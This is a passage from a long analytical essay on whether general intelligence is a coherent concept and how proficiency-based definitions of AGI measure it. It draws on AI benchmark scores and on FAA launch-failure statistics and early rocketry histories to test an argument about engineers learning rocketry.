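Blake Richards, whose doubts about AGI Byrnes answered, accepts the main limit on the theorem. In the interview that Byrnes quotes in *Response to Blake Richards*, Richards says the theorem makes it impossible for anything to be good at literally everything, but that the proof covers all possible tasks, including bizarre ones that nobody needs an AI to do. He says no mathematical proof exists for the tasks people care about, so he relies on intuition for those. He expects that a system could be good at a remarkably wide range of them but not at everything people might hope for, because at some point its designers must decide where it will "place its bets".

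This claim is more reasonable but also much weaker. Richards says that humans prove a human level of generality is possible, and he doesn't rule out greater generality. Byrnes prefers to use "general" to mean "not specific" rather than "universal", and in that sense Richards has already granted that people are general. The rest of the claim is a conjecture that being good at more of the useful tasks means being worse at some of them. That may well be true, but we would have to study actual learners to find out.

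### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI research give up AGI as its goal. The paper considers two reasons for calling people general. An average educated adult can do many kinds of things, such as planning, moving about and thinking abstractly, and people can also train for almost any job, from plumbing to medicine. The paper argues that both reasons are circular, because they define generality by what humans do and then treat humans as the model of it.

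They argue that humans adapt very well, but only within the range of tasks they evolved to address. Even Magnus Carlsen, they write, is good at chess only by human standards, since with modern computers it isn't particularly difficult to write a program that plays far better. They also mention echolocation, which some animals can do well and people can't.

Both examples concern only what Byrnes calls downstream tasks. Humans also wrote the chess programs, and humans who couldn't navigate by echo built sonar.

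The paper also makes a more formal argument against definitions of AGI. According to the paper, a good definition must describe something feasible, be consistent, and allow progress to be measured. If a definition covers every computable task, it argues, the no-free-lunch theorem makes what it describes infeasible. If a definition covers only some tasks, such as those that people can do or those that employers pay for, it is inconsistent because it calls something general that isn't.

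The second half of the dilemma assumes that "general" means universal, which Hassabis disputes. The first half treats two arguments as one. Goldfeder and colleagues restate the theorem in terms of energy; they argue that a system dividing a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each. But the theorem would hold even for a learner with unlimited energy, so the energy argument is a separate one. It also assumes that a learner must divide its effort among all the tasks in advance. The bridge engineer learned things that are useful in many professions, rather than dividing her education among all of them, and if her employer asks for a rocket, she can spend the next five years on rockets.

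The paper proposes Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) in place of AGI. A system has SAI if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. The measure of SAI is how quickly the system acquires new skills.

This is a version of the skill-acquisition view, and Goldfeder and colleagues say that their definition is most similar to Chollet's. They differ from him mainly in refusing to call such an ability general and in rejecting human performance as the standard for measuring progress, although their definition still requires a system to exceed human performance. Speed is also a cruder measure than his because it ignores what a system already knew. Later in the paper, they write of both speed and efficiency under realistic limits on resources, which brings them closer to his view.

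Unlike Chollet's measure, SAI also sets a threshold. The engineers might learn rocketry in record time, which would show great adaptability, but no group of ordinary people can adapt to exceed humans at everything humans do. SAI is a target for machines, so it doesn't replace the concept of general intelligence that the rocket argument relies on.

The definition of SAI has trouble meeting the paper's own criteria. The paper says that SAI avoids the problem of feasibility because it concerns adapting to useful tasks rather than performing tasks. But the no-free-lunch theorem applies to learners, so switching from performing to adapting doesn't avoid the problem. Only the restriction to useful tasks makes SAI feasible, and the same restriction would make a definition of AGI equally feasible. The paper also admits that it doesn't define usefulness precisely. Without a definition, we don't know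 which tasks to time, or how to rank a system that learns languages quickly against one that learns to use machinery quickly. The paper calls testing every skill separately a Sisyphean task, but measuring how fast a system acquires every skill would be no easier.

The case for specialisation is stronger when it concerns how AI systems perform. AlphaFold did so well at predicting the shapes of proteins because its designers fitted both its structure and its training to that one problem. Training a system on several tasks at once can help if the tasks share some structure. It can also make the system worse at one of them if they compete for the same capacity, which researchers call negative transfer. Some large models deal with this by sending each query to a part of the network that specialises in such queries. The paper argues that tasks as different as predicting protein shapes and folding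 laundry should be given to separate AI systems.

Goldfeder and colleagues allow that a broad system might match the protein specialist if it had a specialised part for proteins. This exception covers most of what defenders of AGI want, since few of them insist that a general mind must use the same circuits for everything. SAI itself seems to need a broad base, because Goldfeder and colleagues write that a system must learn generic knowledge to specialise in a wide range of tasks. They recommend self-supervised learning, in which a system learns from the structure of unlabelled data, and a world model, an internal simulation that lets the system plan.

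### When specialists are the better bargain

Even if general intelligence is possible, it may be a poor thing to build. Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, began with the historical record. Since 1956, AI researchers had hoped for general intelligence but got programs that played chess or won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and could do little else. He thought this record should lower our estimate of how feasible general intelligence is. This part of his argument is less convincing now. The Decoder reports that Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's work on its Gemini models, said in 2026 that he would probably have called current models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier. He added that they still cannot learn from experience.

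Armstrong's other argument is a small model, which doesn't depend on the record. It has three kinds of intelligence, social, spatial and scientific, each on a scale from 0 to 100. A mind's power is the product of its three scores, so a very low score in one drags down the whole. He then asks us to imagine that the following three minds take equal effort to build:

| Social, spatial, scientific | Sum of the scores | Power (product) |
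|---|---|---|
| (10, 10, 10) | 30 | 1,000 |
| (20, 20, 5) | 45 | 2,000 |
| (100, 5, 5) | 110 | 2,500 |

The most lopsided mind is the most powerful, although multiplying the scores would normally favour balance. If every point took the same effort, 30 points would give a power of 1,000 when divided equally and only 500 when divided as (20, 5, 5). The specialist wins because it gets 110 points for the effort that gets the generalist 30.

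The argument therefore depends on whether specialised ability takes that little effort to build, and Armstrong claims only that it could. High social intelligence might be fairly easy to build but so delicately balanced that adding spatial ability would upset it. An AI might also find it easier to improve itself in a narrow field. The result is sensitive to the numbers. If the same effort produced a generalist with 14 in each ability, its power of 2,744 would beat the specialist's.

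Armstrong also has to assume that specialists don't combine well. In his example, putting (100, 5, 5) and (5, 100, 5) into one brain produces only (21, 21, 5), with a power of 2,205, which is less than either had alone. Combining them without loss would produce (100, 100, 5), with a power of 50,000. He grants that people in organisations come closer to general intelligence than individuals do, though he adds that institutions have blind spots of their own. A rocket company can still employ a propulsion specialist and a structures specialist without making either worse at the job.

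Armstrong added the model to his post after an objection from Wei Dai, a computer engineer. People have specialised in hundreds or thousands of fields, such as chemical engineering and programming, for which no specialised intelligence ever evolved. Wei Dai asked how this could happen unless building a general intelligence and letting it specialise is one of the best ways to become good at a particular thing. He suggested that if specialists were always better, specialised species should already have evolved to fill these niches.

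The point about empty niches is doubtful, because there was no chemical industry for a species to adapt to. But people's success in fields that didn't exist when their brains evolved still needs an explanation. Armstrong replied that a little understanding and planning can achieve a lot, and that people depend heavily on what earlier generations have learned. He also thought that people would rank low on any measure not designed around humans, and that they would be very bad, for instance, at predicting what a complicated computer program chosen at random will do. Wei Dai answered that nothing with limited computing power could predict that.

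His objection is also a problem for Goldfeder and colleagues, who say that people adapt well only within the range of tasks they evolved to address. Taken literally, that range includes finding food and getting on with relatives but excludes chemical engineering, which people can learn, so the claim is false. They could say that chemical engineering draws on abilities that evolved for other purposes, such as handling objects and following instructions. But then the range also includes rocketry, programming and surgery, and a learner that can specialise in all of those is general by any ordinary standard.

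Another commenter on the post suggests that both sides could be partly right. The closest thing to general intelligence in the brain might be something that learns skills by producing more specialised abilities for each field. It would work well only where people can translate the field into forms the brain already handles, such as pictures or stories. Rocketry translates well, since an engineer can draw a combustion chamber and hold a model of it in her hand, but LeCun's scrambled optic nerve would not.

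### How much of the dispute is about words

Much of the disagreement is over the word "general". In the AI Podcast interview, LeCun was willing to speak of "human-level" intelligence instead. He and his co-authors accept that people can quickly learn a wide range of impressive things, and Hassabis accepts that every finite system is specialised to some degree. Without using the word "general", both sides could agree that the engineers don't know how to build a rocket, could probably learn, and could not learn everything.

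The two men are also closer on current AI than their exchange suggests. LeCun doesn't think large language models will reach human-level intelligence. Fortune (2026) reports that Hassabis said at Davos in January 2026 that there was a 50% chance of AGI within the decade, but not from models built exactly like today's. He thought one or two more breakthroughs might be necessary. They disagree about timing, since LeCun calls people who expect AGI in a year or two delusional, but accepting either forecast doesn't commit someone to a view on whether human intelligence is general.

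The word "general" can still be applied to intelligence despite LeCun's criticism. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), a philosophy paper, defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments, and denies that it is a single unified capacity. By this definition, a mind that is very bad at chess can still have general intelligence.

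One factual disagreement remains, about how breadth affects performance. Goldfeder and colleagues expect a system that has to do many things to be worse at each than a specialist with the same resources. Byrnes expects much of what a mind learns in one field to help it in the next. Researchers could test this by giving a broad system and a specialist the same training budget, comparing them at the specialist's own task, and then adding more fields to the broad system's training. Breadth would be a disadvantage if the broad system fell further behind with every added field, but specialising would have no benefit if the broad system kept up or pulled ahead. Training on several tasks sometimes helps and sometimes hurts, so the answer probably varies with the tasks, and we can't use a theorem about all possible problems to work out which effect is larger for the ones people care about. For the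 engineers, the question is whether ten years of building bridges would make rocketry easier to learn or would only delay their start.

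## Generality as measured proficiency across many fields

Suppose two engineers apply for a job whose duties will change every year. One has designed bridges, pumps and a hospital ventilation system, and has also learned accounting. The other has designed bridges for twenty years and says, perhaps truthfully, that he could have learned the rest. The employer has evidence that the first engineer can learn new fields, but has to take the second engineer's word for it. If the second engineer never learns another skill, nobody can tell him apart from someone who is unable to learn one.

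This is the strongest reason to judge generality by performance over a wide range of fields. Judging this way also rules out the excuse that someone hasn't learned a task *yet*, because only her current ability counts. Chollet would object that developers can produce skill at a task by supplying enough training data. Testing many fields makes this harder, since hundreds of skills require far more data than one, and a tester can choose the fields after training has ended. But it doesn't fully answer the objection, because developers train large language models on text about nearly everything.

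Measuring generality this way requires deciding how many fields to include and how much skill to require in each. In 2023, Morris and colleagues proposed "levels of AGI" that treat breadth and depth separately and grade performance by human percentiles. More recent proposals have very different requirements, and today's language models already meet the least demanding ones.

### Competence without universal mastery

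Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued in a 2026 Comment in *Nature* that current language models have general intelligence. Erika Johnson, who reported on the Comment for the university, explains that they require breadth and depth for general intelligence. Breadth means abilities in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. Depth means strong performance in those domains. They don't require perfection, a human-like design or superhuman ability. They also don't require mastery of every task, since no person has it.

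Like the rocket argument, this rejects a requirement because people don't meet it, so it won't persuade LeCun, who denies that people are general.

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The Turing-test tier consists of basic literacy and adequate conversation. In March 2025, other researchers at the same university found that people in a Turing test judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, more often than they judged the real humans to be human. The expert tier consists of gold-medal performance at olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several domains, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues think the best models have reached the expert tier, and Chen concludes that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

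A bridge engineer easily meets the Turing-test tier but would probably fail the expert tier, because few engineers could win an olympiad medal or solve doctoral problems outside their own subject. The tiers therefore have to be grades of evidence rather than requirements, as Johnson describes them. The engineer passes because of her conversation and ordinary competence. A team of such engineers passes if its members do, even if they know nothing about rockets.

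The same evidence may be weaker for a machine, however. When a person solves olympiad problems, we can guess what else she can do because we know what other people who solve them can do. We can be fairly sure, for instance, that she will remember the competition next week, but we can't assume this about a language model.

Chen and colleagues answer some objections of this kind. They note that models invent facts, but people also have false memories. They argue that critics who demand perfect reliability or instant learning ask for more than we ask of any individual. They also hold that general intelligence may produce speed and efficiency but isn't defined by them, whereas Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency at learning. Their reply about instant learning is fair, but it doesn't answer the objection to a system that retains nothing from one day to the next.

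*Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues switch from the term "general intelligence" to "AGI". The switch could mislead readers who take AGI to mean a machine that can do most paid work. A bridge engineer can't do most people's jobs, so a language model might be as generally intelligent as she is and still be unable to do them.

### The well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as a well-educated adult's. To make this testable, the paper uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of statistical work on mental tests. The theory divides intelligence into broad abilities and each of those into narrower ones. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities, each worth ten points, and a total of 100 signifies AGI.

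| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Among the narrower abilities, GPT-5 lost two of the four points for induction, which means discovering the rule behind a pattern, and the single point for adaptation. In one test of adaptation, a player sorts cards by an unstated rule and is told only whether each choice is right or wrong. In memory retrieval, both models earned four of the six points for producing ideas fluently and none of the four for avoiding made-up facts.

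Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience. One sample question is what topic the user and a third person discussed yesterday. This test of proficiency therefore includes a test of learning, but that part counts for only a tenth of the total score. People who identify generality with skill acquisition would give learning far more weight.

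The test has no fixed set of questions. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks, give examples and leave graders to assess a system by hand with the best tests available. This makes it harder for a developer to raise a score by training on the answers, but two graders may give the same system different scores.

The bridge engineer would do well but would probably not score 100%. The sample questions cover the pose of ancient Greek statues, the Guardian Council in Iran, rhythm and musical judgement, and an integral of a kind many engineers have not had to solve since university. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the test, rather than anyone with a degree. If 100% is the pass mark, most well-educated adults fail a test meant to check for the abilities of a well-educated adult. A team would come closer, since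 each member could answer the questions in the fields they know. But Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure what one educated person can do, not the combined knowledge of many.

Whether the engineer can design or build a rocket doesn't affect her score, because the test excludes specialised know-how of economic value.

### How an average hides a zero

A total out of 100 can hide a complete failure in one ability. The table compares the ordinary average of ten scores with their geometric mean, which is the tenth root of their product.

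| Scores, each out of 100 | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 90 in all ten abilities | 90 | 90 |
| 100 in nine, 1 in the tenth | 90.1 | 63.1 |
| 100 in nine, 0 in the tenth | 90 | 0 |

The mind in the last row has the same ordinary average as the one in the first. Hendrycks and colleagues use this example, warning that a system with a total of 90% and a zero for memory storage would suffer from a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total.

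Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, wants the total score to penalise imbalance. He calculates a range of means, from the ordinary average through the geometric mean to the still stricter harmonic mean, and averages the results. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58% by the ordinary average (one point above the original figure) to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%.

These totals depend on how Fourati handles zeros. A geometric mean that includes a zero is always zero, so he replaces each zero with a millionth of full marks. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. If he had used a hundredth instead, it would have been about 39%. A model's score of zero on a test gives us no reason to prefer either replacement value.

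A zero should affect the overall score if other abilities depend on the missing one. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest parts limit its power however good the others are. But some abilities don't limit the others in this way. A deaf engineer might score zero for auditory processing, which would make her geometric mean zero, but nobody would say that she has no general intelligence. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech but whose loss of movement did not diminish his intelligence.

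Amnesia is more serious than deafness because it would stop an engineer from filling the other gaps in her abilities. An engineer who could form no lasting memories might still design bridges with the skills she already had, but she couldn't study rocketry, because she would forget each day's reading by the next morning. That is a good reason to say she lacks general intelligence if it means being able to become good at many things, though she might still have it if it means already being good at them.

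An engineer with amnesia could keep a notebook. Developers do something similar when they let a model work with very long texts to make up for its lack of lasting memory, or give it a search engine to make up for its unreliable recall. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". They think the workarounds hide the weakness and that using long texts fails on work that takes days or weeks. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, compares testing a model without its tools to testing a literate person while forbidding them to write. Krakauer is surely right about an engineer who looks up steel grades in a handbook, but an engineer with amnesia would also have to remember that the notebook existed and know what to look for in it.

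Whether a mind has a zero also depends on how finely the tester divides its abilities. GPT-5's respectable six points for auditory processing all come from recognising speech and from the quality of its own voice. It scored zero for telling speech sounds apart, for rhythm and for music. When Fourati applies the geometric mean to these narrower abilities, GPT-5's score for auditory processing falls almost to zero. If we divide engineering finely enough, every bridge designer has a zero for rocket engines. A rule that disqualifies any mind with a zero would then require some proficiency at every task, which nobody has. Anyone proposing such a rule therefore needs to say which abilities are essential and why.

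### Better than nine professionals in ten

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) sets a much higher bar. Its survey defines AGI as a commercially available AI system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do this at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote instead describes the bar as beating the *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

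Even this standard is weaker than hyperproficiency, since it ignores physical work and allows failure at a tenth of the tasks in each occupation, but no human has ever met it. The bridge engineer may be better than nine in ten of her colleagues, but she would be a poor lawyer, translator or actuary. Her team would also fail unless it recruited someone from the top tenth of every occupation the standard covers, which would make it more like a cross-section of the economy than a team.

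Designing rockets is mostly desk work, so the engineers' ignorance of rocketry does count against them under the survey's definition. If general intelligence required this much, the rocket argument could no longer assume that the engineers have it. But the definition is meant to give forecasters a definite event to predict, not to settle what general intelligence requires. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if that happens, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, who have strong records of prediction, expected it in 2047. Chen and colleagues think AGI already exists, but they could accept those forecasts without changing their minds about any existing model.

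It is also hard to test whether a system meets a standard based on occupations. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on a benchmark of work tasks from OpenAI, yet the economic effects of AI remained muted. Epoch AI attributes this to benchmarks favouring clean, closed-ended tasks that evaluators can run quickly, while real work is messier. Calculating the shape of a rocket nozzle is a clean task, but finding out why the third nozzle cracked when the first two didn't may involve discovering that a supplier changed an alloy without telling anyone. A test that judges generality by performance has to include this messier work, even though it is much harder to score.

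### The g factor in people

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single factor, *g*, explains why people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others. Statisticians can calculate such a factor by finding the one dimension that captures the most variation in people's scores. According to Krakauer, it typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation. It also helps predict how well people do their jobs.

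A high *g* doesn't make anyone good at everything. Correlations depend on how people compare with one another, not on how good they are in absolute terms. If every engineer's score on every test fell by 40 points, the correlations would stay the same, even though every engineer would be doing much worse. Since *g* leaves about half of the variation unexplained, someone with a high *g* can also do badly on a particular test.

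If everyone gets zero on a test, that test can't correlate with anything, because the scores don't vary. Engineers who have never worked on rockets would all get zero on designing a rocket engine. A study of *g* among them could therefore find a strong general factor without showing that they all lack this skill.

Psychologists also disagree about what causes the correlations. Some think that *g* reflects a real property of the brain, such as how fast or efficiently it works. Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that each test draws on a sample of many small processes, and that tests correlate because their samples overlap. Others think that abilities help one another develop. Fourati cites the correlations as a sign that abilities reinforce one another, which supports his penalty for imbalance. If Thomson was right, the same correlations could arise without any ability depending on another.

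### The g factor in AI models

Krakauer looks for a similar factor in AI by treating models as test-takers and benchmarks as tests. His data cover 39 models from 2019 to 2025 and 14 benchmarks, although many scores are missing. Nineteen models have scores on all five core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. One factor explains 90% of the variation in scores, far more than in people.

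Part of this only reflects progress over time. A model from 2025 beats one from 2023 at nearly everything, so scores on all the benchmarks rise together. When Krakauer removes this trend, the share of variation that one factor explains falls to 77%. He also compares models released around the same time, and finds that one factor explains 92% of the variation among those from March 2023 to March 2024, but 77% among those from April to September 2024. Krakauer's explanation is that developers at first all built larger versions of the same kind of network and later began to specialise.

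That may be right, but each period has only seven models, so a few different releases could have changed the result considerably. Krakauer also reports a share of 64% for models released after September 2024, based on four models and four benchmarks. He suspects a second factor has emerged, separating reasoning from recall, but says he has too little data to confirm it.

Krakauer's evidence for trade-offs between abilities is weaker. When he subtracts the shared factor from the scores, what remains on one benchmark tends to be negatively correlated with what remains on another, with an average correlation of −0.24. He concludes that gaining some abilities makes models weaker in others. But the five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the shared factor, so the remainders for each model must add up to roughly zero. If a model is above its own general level on one benchmark, it has to be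 below it on others. With five benchmarks whose remainders vary about equally, this alone produces an average correlation of −0.25. The average is therefore almost no evidence of trade-offs. The pattern of individual correlations is more informative. The remainders for competition mathematics are positively correlated with those for graduate-level science, and those for arithmetic with those for programming.

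A strong shared factor can also appear when every model completely lacks some ability. None of the five core benchmarks tests lasting memory, for which Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a zero. If all 19 models had also scored zero on such a test, adding it would not have changed the correlations among the five. So Krakauer's result shows that models good at one of these benchmarks tend to be good at the rest, but not that any model is good at everything people can do.

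### Changes since the 2025 scores

In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website still showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Models have improved considerably since then. On Epoch AI's index, which combines results from many benchmarks, GPT-4 scores about 126, Gemini 3 Pro reached 153 in November 2025, and Claude Fable 5 reached 162 in June 2026. Like any average, such an index can rise steadily while one ability stays at zero. Oriol Vinyals said in 2026 that models still can't learn from experience, which suggests that memory storage may be such an ability.

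The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark puts a system in environments it has never seen and leaves it to work out what to do. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, although a version of GPT-5.5 led Epoch AI's index when it was released. These scores don't show how well the models released since then handle unfamiliar environments.

A model might do better in such environments if its developer gave it software that tracked what it had already tried. Hendrycks and colleagues might call that software another contortion, while Krakauer would probably count it as part of the system.

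## How newcomers have fared at building rockets

The rocket argument depends on the premise that capable engineers with no aerospace background would fail to build a rocket. Most people accept this premise without checking it, and those who reply to the argument usually dispute it only for teams that can get help. Launch records show how often newcomers fail, though they can't settle what "general" means. The histories of particular teams show how much expertise those teams had when they started.

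### How often first launches fail

A rocket's first flight is risky whoever builds it. On 30 March 2025, Spectrum, a rocket built by the German company Isar Aerospace, lost control soon after lift-off in Norway and exploded when it hit the sea. Slingshot's *ISAR Spectrum maiden failure* treats this as an ordinary result. In Slingshot's launch database, 18 of 40 first flights of new rockets since 2010 failed. The failure rate fell to 7 of 26 for second flights and 1 of 18 for third flights.

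That drop comes partly from learning, since a team finds out a lot from a lost rocket, and partly from selection. Two American rockets, Terran 1 and RS-1, each flew once, in 2023, and failed, so they raise the failure rate for first flights but aren't counted among second flights.

Slingshot's figures combine newcomers with companies that have launched rockets for decades. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a reason to separate them, because it licenses commercial launches and has to judge how likely a rocket is to endanger people on the ground. For a rocket with fewer than two flights, its current rule, section 450.131 of the Code of Federal Regulations, requires an estimate of its probability of failure that accounts for all earlier rockets developed and launched in similar circumstances. The rule contains no failure rates. An older section, 417.224, *Probability of failure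 analysis*, required much the same until March 2026.

In 2000, the FAA proposed giving every new rocket the same failure probability, 0.31 for its first 15 flights and 0.10 for the next 15. The FAA's *Guide to Probability of Failure Analysis for New Expendable Launch Vehicles* (2005) replaced this with estimates based on who had built the rocket, and a later handbook extended the guide's count to 2008. *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, by Cross and Vesely of NASA (2018), separately counts American rockets from experienced developers.

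| Source | Launches counted | Period | Failures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAA guide | New developers | 1980–2002 | 8 of 11 | 73% |
| FAA guide | Experienced developers | 1980–2002 | 5 of 18 | 28% |
| FAA handbook | New developers, first launches | 1980–2008 | 13 of 16 | 81% |
| FAA handbook | Experienced developers, first launches | 1980–2008 | 7 of 24 | 29% |
| Cross and Vesely | Experienced US developers, first two launches | 1980–2017 | 15 of 151 | 10% |

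The samples are small, but the difference between new and experienced developers is too large to explain by chance. In the handbook's count, 20 of 40 first launches failed. If those failures had been distributed randomly among the launches, the probability of new developers having 13 or more of them would have been about 1 in 650.

The size of the difference depends on what counts as a failure. Four more of the experienced developers' first flights went wrong without ending early. The FAA advises analysts to count such a flight as a failure unless the flight clearly could not endanger anyone. Counting all four raises the experienced developers' failure rate to 11 of 24, or 46%, still well below 81%.

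Cross and Vesely's much lower rate comes mostly from their definitions. They count a rocket as new if it has a new upper stage or a different arrangement of boosters, and they include only developers with at least five successful launches. Many of their "new" rockets are therefore existing designs with one change. This makes the comparison useful, because it suggests that people who change one thing at a time seldom fail.

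To estimate the probability that a new developer's new rocket will fail, the FAA's handbook combines first and second flights, which gives 20 failures in 26 launches. The resulting range is 0.67 to 0.85, with a midpoint of 0.76. Analysts are supposed to use the top of the range because the estimate is meant to protect the public.

### Who counts as a new developer

In the handbook's tables, a developer counts as experienced if it has put at least one rocket into orbit and has shown a probability of dangerous failure no higher than 33%. All other developers count as new. These categories are based on a company's launch record, not on what its employees know, and none of the figures above describes bridge engineers.

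This produces some surprising newcomers. The handbook lists India's PSLV, first launched in 1993, as a new developer's rocket, although India's space agency had reached orbit with an earlier rocket in 1980. The agency presumably did not meet the second condition, because most of its early launches had gone wrong. The list also includes a 2008 rocket from ATK, which made the solid-fuel motors for the Space Shuttle's boosters, and that rocket failed too.

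The three first launches that succeeded were Ariane 1, Shavit and Pegasus. Ariane drew on French engineers whose country had launched its own satellite in 1965. Shavit came out of Israel's missile programme, and Pegasus used motors from an established maker of missile motors. So even the successful "new" developers had specialists, and most teams with specialists still failed. If professional rocket engineers at a new company lose their first rocket four times in five, a team with no rocket engineers will surely do worse.

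More recent newcomers have done better. Slingshot lists successful first flights for Tianlong-2, from a private Chinese company, and Blue Origin's New Glenn. But Blue Origin had existed for more than 20 years by then and had flown a smaller rocket to the edge of space many times.

The FAA's definition may also make experience look more valuable than it is. A developer whose rockets keep failing never becomes "experienced", however many years it spends on them. The comparison is therefore partly between teams that have succeeded before and teams that haven't, and some of the successful teams may have been better from the start. The 2005 guide and the current regulation both list team members' work experience as a separate factor. But according to the guide, there are too few launches to divide the record up by every factor on its list, so the published rates don't show how much a team gains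 by hiring people who have done the work before.

The FAA's draft *Probability of Failure Analysis*, opened for comment in August 2025 (FAA, 2025), includes an example based on the first two flights of new rockets by new operators, in which 19 of 67 flights failed. It groups these flights by whether the operator had built a rocket before and whether the engine was new. One group failed in 10 of 14 flights, while the other two failed in 4 of 27 and 5 of 26. The draft doesn't state which combination had the highest failure rate, but it defines a "brand new" developer as one that has no previous experience and is using a new engine, which suggests that the group of 14 flights came from such developers. The figures are there to illustrate a statistical method, so they deserve less weight than the handbook's list of named rockets. If they are roughly right, a new company with some relevant background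 is much closer to an experienced one than the 81% suggests.

The draft also describes a "fail fast, fail forward" approach, in which some developers launch early and fix what breaks. It reports that their first flights fail more often than those of developers who try to remove every weakness before launch. A team that launches early may still reach orbit sooner than a more careful rival, even after three failures.

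### SpaceX and the Falcon 1

SpaceX, which people often cite as proof that outsiders can build rockets, relied on engineers with aerospace experience. Elon Musk had made his money from internet companies and had never built a rocket when he founded it in 2002. He read textbooks and questioned people in the industry, then hired engineers. Tom Mueller, who took charge of the engines, had spent years developing rocket engines at the aerospace company TRW. Chris Thompson, who led work on the structure, came from Boeing, and Hans Koenigsmann, who led work on the electronics, came from a small space company called Microcosm.

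SpaceX therefore fits the open version of the rocket task, which allows hiring. Its founder, Musk, was new to rocketry, but the people who designed the engine had experience in it. SpaceX is a good example for the usual reply, since Musk noticed what expertise he lacked and hired people who had it, but it isn't evidence that a team could build a rocket without specialists.

Even with them, SpaceX needed four attempts to reach orbit with its first rocket, the Falcon 1:

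- **March 2006:** a corroded nut let fuel leak, and the fire shut down the engine about half a minute into the flight.
- **March 2007:** the second stage lost control as propellant sloshed about in its tank, and the rocket reached space but not orbit.
- **August 2008:** the first stage, still producing a little thrust after it had separated, ran into the second.
- **September 2008:** the rocket reached orbit.

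Under the FAA's 2005 guide, SpaceX's three failures in three flights gave its fourth launch about a one-in-five chance of success. Once a rocket has flown twice, the FAA estimates its probability of failure from its own flights. Two failures in two flights give a probability of 0.72 for the third flight, and three in three give 0.79 for the fourth. The FAA also accepts a simpler method, which adds one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to the record. Three failures in three flights then become four in five, or 0.80. The FAA can adjust these figures if the developer has fixed the cause of a failure, as SpaceX had tried to do each time.

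Musk has said that SpaceX, having lost its first three rockets, could not have survived another failure. If the fourth had failed too, anyone who remembered the company would now cite it as proof that outsiders can't build rockets, even though the people who worked there would have been just as able. One company's success or failure is therefore a poor basis for a claim about what newcomers can do.

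### Two groups that taught themselves

No well-documented group fits the closed version, because anyone serious enough to spend years on a rocket will read about rocketry. We have to infer the closed version's result from teams that knew more and still failed, which is about as safe as any inference in this subject.

A group at the California Institute of Technology in the 1930s comes close to the study version, with books and test equipment but no specialists. Frank Malina was a graduate student in aeronautics, Jack Parsons was a self-taught chemist who had worked with explosives, and Edward Forman was a mechanic. Theodore von Kármán, the head of the aeronautics laboratory, let them use its facilities. Hardly anyone in the country could have taught them rocketry. Malina visited Robert Goddard, who had launched the first liquid-fuelled rocket ten years earlier, but Goddard was secretive and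 told him little.

The group first tested a small motor in October 1936, in a dry canyon near Pasadena. On the last attempt that day, an oxygen line caught fire and whipped around on the ground while the experimenters ran. By January 1937, they had a motor that ran for 44 seconds. The government began funding the group in 1939, and in 1941 their rockets helped a small aeroplane take off. In 1945, the much larger organisation that had grown out of the group launched the WAC Corporal, an unmanned rocket that climbed to about 70 kilometres.

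Nine years passed between the Caltech group's first motor test and a rocket that came near the edge of space, and the group had military funding for most of that time. Its members were also unusually well prepared. Malina knew the mathematics of fluids, Parsons knew about combustible materials, and von Kármán was among the best aerodynamicists alive. A team of bridge engineers would start with less relevant knowledge. But the Caltech group had to discover things that anyone can now look up, so its progress is more impressive than it looks from the dates alone.

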